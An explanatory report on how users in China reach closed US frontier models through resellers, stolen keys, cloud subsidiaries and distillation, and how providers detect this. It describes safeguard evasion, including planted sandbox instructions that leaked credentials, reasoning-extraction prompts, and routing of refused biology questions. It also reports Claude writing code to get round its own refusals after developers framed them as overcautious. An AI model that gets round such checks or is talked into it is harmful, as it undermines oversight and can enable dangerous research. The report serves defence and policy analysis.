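# Chinese state-linked access to US frontier AI models: how it happens, how providers detect it, and who must be told

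## Who may use US frontier models and what counts as unauthorised access

Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, come mostly from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As of June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its models in China, including Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Chinese companies, contractors, military researchers and groups linked to Chinese intelligence have used them anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) drew more than 16 million answers from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US officials treat such access as a security problem. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), barred Anthropic from letting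 foreign nationals use its models. The extent of the Chinese state's involvement varies widely from case to case, as does whether anyone broke a law.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer at a company in Shenzhen wants Claude to find a fault in a piece of software. She is not eligible for Claude.ai, the consumer service, because Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* limits it to people who are physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. So she buys credit from a proxy reseller, a service that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, and changes one address in her coding software so that her requests go to the reseller's server. The server attaches the credentials of one of the reseller's accounts and forwards the request, either to Anthropic or to a cloud platform that also sells Claude. The answer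 returns by the same route. When a cloud platform is involved, the request passes from user to reseller to cloud platform to provider (the company that develops the model and sells access to it). Only the reseller deals directly with both the user and the company supplying access.

The forwarding works because companies sell businesses access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. A request together with its answer is called an exchange. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill but not the person using it. Anyone who has a copy of the key can use it until someone cancels it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal case in which an attacker used an AI key stolen from a victim to run operations against other organisations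 for roughly three weeks.

Most customers who send other people's requests through their own API key are doing nothing wrong. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a company to run a tutoring app that sends students' requests to Claude. The terms also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, require it to help Anthropic verify its identity and use of the service, and forbid it to resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. From the outside, an unapproved reseller can look much like a popular app.

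Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud platforms Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry, the three named in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. A customer on these platforms typically has its account with the cloud company and is billed by it, so the cloud company holds records about the customer that Anthropic may lack.

If the Shenzhen engineer's request comes through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic can see the text, the time, the account, the payment method, the internet (IP) address of the last machine in the chain and the request's metadata (technical details that software attaches automatically). It does not see her name, employer or city unless something in that data reveals them, and it does not see her purpose. In one prompt that Anthropic published as typical of the copying campaigns, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst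 and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of ordinary customers might ask the same thing. The prompt became suspicious only when variants of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and answers and so has less to examine afterwards.

### Three companies, three sets of rules

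OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where OpenAI does business, and China is not among them. OpenAI has no separate list of excluded countries and treats any place missing from this one as unsupported. Customers can lose their account for either "accessing" or "offering access" from such a place, so the rule applies to resellers as well as their clients. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* extends the block to payment methods from outside the supported countries.

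Google's restrictions are looser than its list of supported regions suggests. Google offers the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tools for developers, in Singapore and Taiwan but not in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It directs developers in unsupported regions to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. In July 2026 the company said that its AI services were available in Hong Kong as well as Singapore, according to the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Vertex probably explains why that statement includes Hong Kong when the list does not.

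Anthropic also restricted access by location at first, then by ownership. Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and Anthropic formally banned this in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer, who called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* notes that the rule also affects customers who access Claude through third-party clouds.

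Anthropic's newest wording dates from 12 November 2026. It covers entities that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and entities controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the mention of people is still useful because the 2025 version's 50% test referred only to companies as owners.

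In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). Anthropic's rule, by contrast, bars the same subsidiaries from using Claude.

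Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies based abroad still face this pressure. According to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), OpenAI says that it admits Chinese-owned entities in places where it can monitor compliance and spot attempts at copying, and that a company's origin is not its only criterion.

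Neither policy has been fully effective. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that OpenAI cut off API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 on suspicion of copying and informed the US government. Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly got around Anthropic's ban by using overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud and VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

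The companies also set rules for middlemen. The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required third-party services that connect users directly to its models to get its approval. These include routers and gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through a single connection. EconoTimes reported that partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An approved router is a lawful business, and it differs from the service the Shenzhen engineer used because it has OpenAI's approval.

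For some of the strongest models, customers have had to be on an approved list as well as have a supported location and an acceptable owner. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, customers first needed clearance from the US government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic had permission to release Mythos 5 only to specific federal agencies and companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026).

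Some evidence suggests that tighter control of the strongest models reduces misuse. Among the misuse cases that Anthropic published for December 2025 to August 2026, only one, a case of illicit copying, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The others involved the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Anthropic selected these cases from the misuse it had detected, and it also credits extra safeguards inside the two stronger models, so the cases don't show how much the access rules contributed.

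### Using a model, distilling it and stealing it

Public argument about "stealing" American AI often runs together three activities that give the person behind them very different things.

Users keep the answers a model gives them, which can be valuable in themselves, such as working code, a translated document or a plan for breaking into a network. The model stays with the provider, which can refuse a request, withdraw the account or retire the model, so an unauthorised user has to keep finding new ways to get access.

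Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends many requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond in a similar way. Anthropic also describes a second method, in which the stronger model produces tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In both cases, a ban stops further collection but does not affect the data already collected or the model trained on it. The provider's safeguards may not carry over to that model.

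The copy is partial, though. It improves mainly on the skills the distiller asked about, and the distiller still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on the companies responsible, but concedes that how much a campaign adds is difficult to measure from outside. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about covertly distilling another company's model against its terms.

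Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, where the provider has no account to suspend and no record of requests to inspect. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Ordinary API requests don't return the weights, so a thief would have to break into the systems that store them or get help from an insider. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 were distillation carried out through exchanges with Claude, and the company did not allege that anyone had taken its weights.

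### What "state-linked" can mean

A user in China is not for that reason an agent of the Chinese government. "State-linked" describes a tie to the state, and the ties differ in strength. From the closest to the loosest:

1. A state agency, such as a ministry, a police bureau or an intelligence service, whose own staff use the model for their work.
2. A military institute: a university or laboratory that answers to the armed forces. Its staff may be doing weapons research or routine academic work.
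3. A contractor, meaning a private company that the state pays for a particular job, for example building surveillance software. Officials set the task and may neither know nor care which model the contractor uses.
4. A researcher with state funding. A grant shows who paid for a project, and on its own it does not show that anyone in government directed the use of a US model.
5. A private company that pursues its own business while officials know what it is doing and let it continue. This tie is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what officials knew.

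A company with none of these ties is a private company, however large. DeepSeek shows why the distinction is needed. Just Security cites dozens of contracts in which the People's Liberation Army bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, and statements by US officials that the company has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence work. The contracts show that the army is a customer for DeepSeek's products, but not whether any official ordered or knew about DeepSeek's use of Claude. Similarly, the 1260H list records the Pentagon's judgement of a parent company, not the purpose of a subsidiary's account in Singapore.

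Anthropic's ownership rule is based on what the Chinese state could demand of a company, so Anthropic does not have to show that the state has demanded anything. That makes sense as a rule about which customers to accept, but the closure of an account under it is not evidence that the customer was linked to the state.

### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

Access to a model is unauthorised when the provider's terms, its regional policy, its access list or the law excludes the user. These rules can exclude different users. For example, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would be an unauthorised user of Claude, but US law would allow OpenAI to serve it.

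A provider's terms are a contract, so the usual remedies for breach are contractual. Anthropic can suspend the account, end the agreement or go to arbitration. Its terms exclude claims for lost profits and, apart from certain third-party claims, cap either side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That may be a small sum for a company that has trained a competing model on the outputs of Anthropic's models, although a customer who signed up under a false name might not be able to rely on the cap.

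The way a user gains access may itself be a crime. Paying with stolen card details is fraud, whatever the user then asks the model. For distillation through fraudulent accounts, a Just Security article considers two further charges: unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, and theft of trade secrets under the Economic Espionage Act. The first looks the better fit because the users relied on false credentials to get past restrictions. The article concludes that legal uncertainty or the difficulty of enforcing an indictment against people in China weakens both charges. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make intentional distillation in breach of a provider's terms a crime, which suggests that such a breach is not clearly a crime already.

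Export law sets different limits from providers' regional policies. The Singapore sales were legal because the controls then in force targeted particular entities and places rather than the technology itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Inclusion on the 1260H list does not make such sales illegal, because the list's restrictions concern procurement. In Anthropic's terms, one clause requires customers to respect its regional policy, and a separate one forbids them to provide access where US or other applicable law prohibits it. The law can also be stricter than the policy. Under the June 2026 controls on Anthropic, the company could be barred from serving a foreign national who lived in a supported country and worked for an approved customer.

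## How users in China reach models that are closed to them

The best-documented way for people in China to use American frontier models is through a proxy reseller, as the Shenzhen engineer did. Others open personal accounts through a VPN, use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, or go through a cloud platform or another company that already has access. These routes overlap because resellers also buy stolen keys and open accounts on cloud platforms.

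The total scale of this access is hard to measure. Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that customers it later found in breach of its usage policies or commercial terms supplied about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans, puts this revenue at roughly $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion and thinks users in China supplied a considerable share of it. That may be right, but the percentage covers every kind of violation in every country and leaves out customers Anthropic didn't catch.

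### Personal accounts

The simplest route is to register an ordinary Claude account with a foreign phone number and payment card, then connect through a VPN so that the traffic appears to come from another country. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people can also buy ready-made accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao or through Telegram. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and implies that some of those users were in China. The figure is suggestive at most, because Singapore's many technology companies could also explain it.

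Anthropic can see more about a user with their own account than about someone who goes through a reseller, because the user's payment details, connections and conversations are all tied to that account. The account can also be closed for reasons unrelated to China. 袁 describes a user who had kept his account for more than a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attracting attention. Anthropic eventually closed it because its system judged him to be under 18. Other users lost new accounts within a minute of opening them.

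Businesses can't easily depend on accounts like these. Resellers appeal to startups and other professional users partly because they offer steadier access.

### Proxy resellers

Chinese developers call a proxy reseller a "transfer station" (中转站). Customers pay in renminbi through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a VPN or a foreign card.

The reseller is in the middle of a longer supply chain, which Qian pieced together from desk research and informal conversations. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment cards, or people, some recruited in poorer countries, who will pass an identity check on someone else's behalf. Some of the reseller's customers are also resellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on Taobao. Few operators run more than one or two links. If Anthropic shuts down a reseller, its replacement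 can use the same account merchants and sell to the same customers.

Resellers operate fairly openly. Six of the roughly 30 tenants of one office building in Beijing's Haidian District sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Public lists rank the better-known services by price and reliability. The business is technically illegal in China too, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, but Qian found that most small resellers do neither and go unpunished. The market was still growing quickly in October 2026, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

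A reseller spreads its customers' requests over a pool of accounts and tries to retire each account before the provider notices it. In February 2026 Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their accounts over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, so no single ban can stop them. The operators replace each account they lose. They obtained many of the fraudulent accounts through programmes for universities, security researchers and startups.

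Banning a whole pool of accounts may not be enough either. Anthropic says that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently customers of the same reseller.

To Anthropic, a reseller's many customers look like the holders of the accounts they use. In one case, someone opened an account with a randomly generated email address, and within days the account had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. It turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to internet addresses shared with a group of accounts it had already banned.

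Qian argues that both Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, misread these networks as something a few Chinese AI companies built to copy American models. Qian describes these companies as a small part of a market that also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Anthropic's own evidence fits this fairly well. The 20,000-account network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, and another buyer of resold access was a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles. A large network of fraudulent accounts is therefore good evidence of a reseller, but it reveals little about the reseller's customers.

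### How resellers undercut the official price

Resellers usually charge about one renminbi for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. According to Qian, their prices are 70% to 90% below Anthropic's.

Part of the discount comes from buying access cheaply. Resellers collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, buy other customers' unused quota, and use discounts meant for companies and universities. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, because a $200 subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how many accounts were opened this way.

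The discount may also be smaller than it looks. A reseller can answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or report more tokens than the customer used. Even an honest reseller can raise the bill by moving a customer's requests between accounts, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account.

Finally, the reseller can keep the customer's transcripts and sell them. Several Chinese developers described resellers that offered cheap access mainly to attract customers and made their profit from the transcripts.

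### Do customers get the model they paid for?

Often they don't, according to three studies that sent the same questions to intermediaries and to the official services and compared the answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models in places where the provider doesn't offer them. It identifies 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of whose authors worked in places such as China. Individuals who did not disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the paper was written.

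The team then tested eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the answers from "GPT-5" most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. In four of the 11 cases, though, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those supplying the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions.

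A service can also supply the right model but give worse results than the official provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers guess that the services had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

That study did not include Claude, but *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did. It tested ten commercial gateways, six of which offered Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the gateway, the researchers' software recognised 58% to 97% of the answers as coming from that model. Anthropic's own API also scored 97%, so the best gateway was indistinguishable from it on this test. For GPT-5, the worst gateway scored 13%.

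In the newest test, *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 services. They asked questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave noticeably different answers from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one cheap service, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, while the official model got all of them right. The gap was almost as wide in a second test about two weeks later.

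Some services that passed may have been cheating too. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a related model, GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. They also found that five services reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

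The studies disagree somewhat about whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only three services to compare. Wu and colleagues found a large difference, but with 20 services it could be chance (p = 0.07). The risk is harder to estimate for a buyer of Claude in China, because both studies that tested Claude covered general or English-language services, and the study closest to the Chinese market did not test it.

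A dishonest intermediary can swap the model or, worse, insert malicious code into its answers or steal from the user. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 400 free services and 28 paid ones bought on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify storefronts. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from the researchers. Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers, but they sent simple requests with no credentials to steal. The danger is greatest for someone like the Shenzhen engineer, whose coding software may act on an answer before she has read it.

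### The trade in transcripts

A reseller that handles an engineer's requests to Claude can store the whole exchange, including her code, Claude's attempts to fix it, her corrections and the version that finally worked. Such records are excellent training material for another model. When Qian wrote in spring 2026, Chinese developers were saying that resellers sold them, and datasets of unclear origin containing Claude's reasoning were circulating online. It was still unverified whether the sales were systematic and who was buying.

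Anthropic has since named SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, as a buyer. It says SenseTime trained models on exchanges with Claude bought from data vendors. The exchanges came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. A company that buys transcripts this way doesn't need Claude accounts to get them, so Anthropic can't stop it by banning the company's accounts. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor training runs.

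According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted the transcripts for training. That is plausible, since MiniMax has an obvious use for them, but the list of models is weak evidence. People go to transfer stations for American models, so a reseller that only wanted to make money might well offer the same ones. Anthropic has not published the evidence that ties the shell company to MiniMax.

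Some users in China have reached Claude without meaning to. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Those affected included engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau, who thought they were using DeepSeek. The project linked Claude to a Chinese state agency, but the engineers probably had not sought that link and may never have known about it.

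### Stolen keys

Companies often leave their API keys exposed in public code on GitHub, the installation files of mobile apps, websites and chatbots. Thieves search these places automatically. One criminal Anthropic investigated downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys.

Some resellers also buy logins stolen with malware. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The software customers installed stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malware stayed on the victim's computer, so the thieves also got the new login when the victim replaced a stolen one.

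Brokers buy the stolen keys and sell them on, often to resellers, who add them to their pools and use each one until its allowance runs out. Stolen keys also appeal to buyers because someone else pays for the usage.

A stolen key also hides the user, because the provider's records show the thief's requests as the owner's. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media in 2026 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. According to Anthropic, the attacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In such a case, Anthropic sees an established customer whose usage has gone up, either because the customer may have launched a new product or because someone may have stolen its key.

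Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked a single OpenAI key to see how much use it would attract, and the people who found it generated 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. An owner who saw the bill would probably cancel the key at once, but losing one key hardly matters to a reseller who has many.

Anthropic says that the resellers used by Chinese AI companies often rely on keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. A customer in Shenzhen could be using a stolen key without knowing it. In the cases that Anthropic describes in most detail, the thieves spoke Russian, Ukrainian or French.

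### Cloud platforms, routing services and zero data retention

Anthropic's ownership rule is harder to enforce on the cloud platforms, because Anthropic depends partly on what the cloud company knows about its customers and is willing to check. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly took advantage of this (see also Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). A subsidiary in a supported country can get access this way without a stolen card or false location, and is stopped only if someone checks who owns it.

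Routing services add another company to the chain. They can move a request from one company's model to another's, which helps ordinary businesses when a provider's service goes down, but also helps someone whose requests a provider keeps refusing.

A case from May 2026 combined most of these methods. Anthropic's biological safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found an AI platform for dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, who worked with civilian and military institutions. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic did not name the countries, so the case shows how the route works but can't be counted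 as a case of access from China.

The platform's developers had three ways of keeping Anthropic at a distance:

- They sent the scientists' requests through servers in the United States, so that the traffic appeared to come from a supported country.
- They used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic could not go back later and read what the scientists had asked.
- When Claude was likely to refuse a request, they passed it to a competitor's model. The scientist still got an answer, and Anthropic saw fewer of the most worrying requests.

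The developers protected their customers better than they protected themselves. For their own programming, they used Claude through resellers and fake accounts, outside the zero-data-retention service. That probably explains how Anthropic knows so much about the platform, including that its developers regarded the scientists as customers who were sensitive to being blocked.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with other companies to take down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through Anthropic's zero-data-retention partners.

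By then the developers had also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers had presented the task as a workaround for a model that refused too many legitimate requests.

Anthropic banned the developers' accounts, but these were easy to replace. The scientists used a channel that belonged to legitimate partners, whom Anthropic could not simply ban. Closing that channel would have required the partners to know who their customers' users were. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models in biology requires retaining some data and checking users' institutions, as well as using classifiers.

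### Vendors and restricted programmes

Anthropic's Mythos models are not available to the general public, so a reseller cannot get one by opening another ordinary account. Outsiders have to go through an organisation that already has access, such as a contractor or a company that tests models. People tried this in two cases from 2026, neither of which involved Chinese users.

In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos through a contractor. Checks on a customer's location and ownership do little to prevent this kind of access, because the contractor passes them. The provider has to rely on the contractor to control who uses its access, or notice use unrelated to the contractor's work.

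The other case was a deliberate attack on the AI industry. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, targeted a vendor that ran automated evaluations of AI. The attacker planted malicious instructions in the vendor's sandbox, the closed environment where the evaluations ran, which caused it to release the credentials stored there, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. The attacker immediately used the stolen keys to continue the break-in and to attack others.

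Over about four days, someone using the same infrastructure attacked roughly 30 more AI companies with similar methods. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, all of which failed.

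## How providers detect unauthorised use

Providers combine several clues to judge whether an account belongs to a reseller or whether its user is in China, because one clue rarely settles either question. These clues include how someone opened and paid for the account, where its requests come from, how many it sends and when, what they contain, and which other accounts follow the same patterns. Software checks these clues, and people investigate the most worrying results. The leading US companies all use several layers of monitoring, with "mixed success", according to Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified before the US Senate in April. She added that they must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A check strict enough to stop every reseller would also turn away many ordinary customers.

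### Sign-up, payment and network signals

When someone opens an account, the provider can check the email address, phone number, payment card and claimed organisation. These checks usually only raise suspicion. For example, the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses and virtual cards (card numbers that a bank or app generates for online payments). Anthropic also describes a bird-flu researcher in an unsupported region who signed up with a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. Many legitimate customers do the same because they dislike spam or worry about fraud. The checks also miss careful fraudsters, since a stolen card carries a real person's name and a hired stand-in can pass an identity check.

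The network check uses each request's IP address and other metadata to estimate the user's country and look up whether the address belongs to a data centre, a known proxy or a home. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Alibaba used residential proxies, which relay requests through household connections so that they appear to come from homes. Travellers and employees on a company VPN cause false alarms.

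Reused infrastructure is better evidence than apparent location. The reseller account used for the grant application for a state-associated laboratory ran on anonymising servers in the United States, which hid its customers, but Anthropic still traced it to a banned group of accounts through its operator's logins.

These checks don't help much against a stolen API key, since the account itself is genuine. The first sign of theft may be an unusually large bill. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that attackers who hijacked corporate AI access and resold it left victims with charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

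### Volume and timing

A volume check counts an account's requests and compares the total with the account's past use or with that of similar customers. In an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) tell providers to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and accounts with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. A reseller that splits one subscription among several customers would fit the first pattern, but so would a programmer who leaves coding agents running overnight.

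The obvious remedy is to limit how much each account can send. But a large network can stay under almost any limit by adding accounts, as Anthropic's figures for four Chinese companies show:

| Company | Requests | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | under 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
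| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | over 3,500 | about 860 |

Moonshot's traffic comes to about 30,000 requests a day, or 5.6 per account. An ordinary user could easily send more in one sitting, so no usable per-account limit would have caught this traffic.

Alibaba's 860 requests a day per account is one every 100 seconds around the clock. That is a lot for a person typing, but coding software can send dozens of requests for a single task. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 6,000 accounts to send the same traffic, and one reseller network had more than 20,000. The cap would have made the campaign more expensive, but it would also have interrupted some of Anthropic's heaviest legitimate users.

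These averages assume that every account was active throughout and carried an equal share of the traffic. If the accounts also served the reseller's other customers, as they may have, their real traffic was higher. Some resellers are less careful, and a simple volume check should flag an account as busy as the one behind the grant application.

Timing can reveal that one program controls many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts produced synchronised traffic with identical patterns, which suggested to Anthropic that software was dividing the work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many genuine customers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch like this is suspicious only if apparently unrelated accounts make it together.

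### Classifiers on content

A content classifier takes a request, the answer, or both, and returns a label or score. The provider can then block the request, send it for a closer check, or count it against the account.

Checking every exchange thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic built a classifier that examines both sides of a conversation to catch harmful answers. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful attempts to get around Claude's safeguards by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and only those it flags go to a slower, more accurate one. Anthropic can accept more false alarms from the first classifier because the second can clear an innocent request before the customer sees a refusal.

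Anthropic uses separate classifiers to find distillation. Among other things, these check for attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it produces before its answer. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. An instruction like that is easy to search for once someone has noticed it.

Distillers can vary their wording. Anthropic found that one company had sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company learned what to avoid from each request that Anthropic blocked. It then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

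A classifier that looks for requests to explain reasoning in full will also flag requests from teachers and data analysts. Even genuine distillation may be legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences.

Other misuse is not visible in the text. The Chinese studio that ran fake dating profiles gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single exchange showed that the app's users thought they were talking to a person, or that they were paying for it. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for account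 abuse.

The content of a request also reveals little about where the user is. A request to fix code looks the same from Shenzhen as from Seattle, and even a request in Chinese could come from a customer in Singapore or California.

### Why linking accounts helps

Fraudulent accounts are probably a small minority, so even a fairly accurate test can raise more false alarms than true ones. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its test catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

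- True alarms: 90% of 5,000 = 4,500
- False alarms: 1% of 995,000 = 9,950
- Share of alarms that are right: 4,500 ÷ 14,450 = 31%

If the provider banned every flagged account, more than two-thirds of the bans would hit innocent customers.

Now suppose the provider checks whether each flagged account shares a payment card, a timing pattern or a prompt template with a group of other flagged accounts, and that 80% of the flagged fraudulent accounts do, compared with 2% of the innocent ones. That leaves 3,600 fraudulent accounts and 199 innocent ones, so about 95% of the remaining accounts are fraudulent. The provider has set aside 900 fraudulent accounts that the first test caught, but it can keep watching them.

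This works only if innocent accounts rarely share the same features. Students on one campus may use the same network on the same evening for the same assignment. Everyone who uses a particular coding tool may send the provider the same long set of instructions. If 20% of the innocent accounts in the example had a link like this, 1,990 of them would still be flagged and only 64% of the flags would be right. A shared payment card is therefore usually stronger evidence than a shared template.

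The provider can also use links to find accounts that its first test missed. If an unflagged account uses the same card as a banned one, someone should review it. But the link has to be strict, because there are so many unflagged accounts. In the example, a link that matched 2% of the innocent ones would add almost 20,000 of them to the review.

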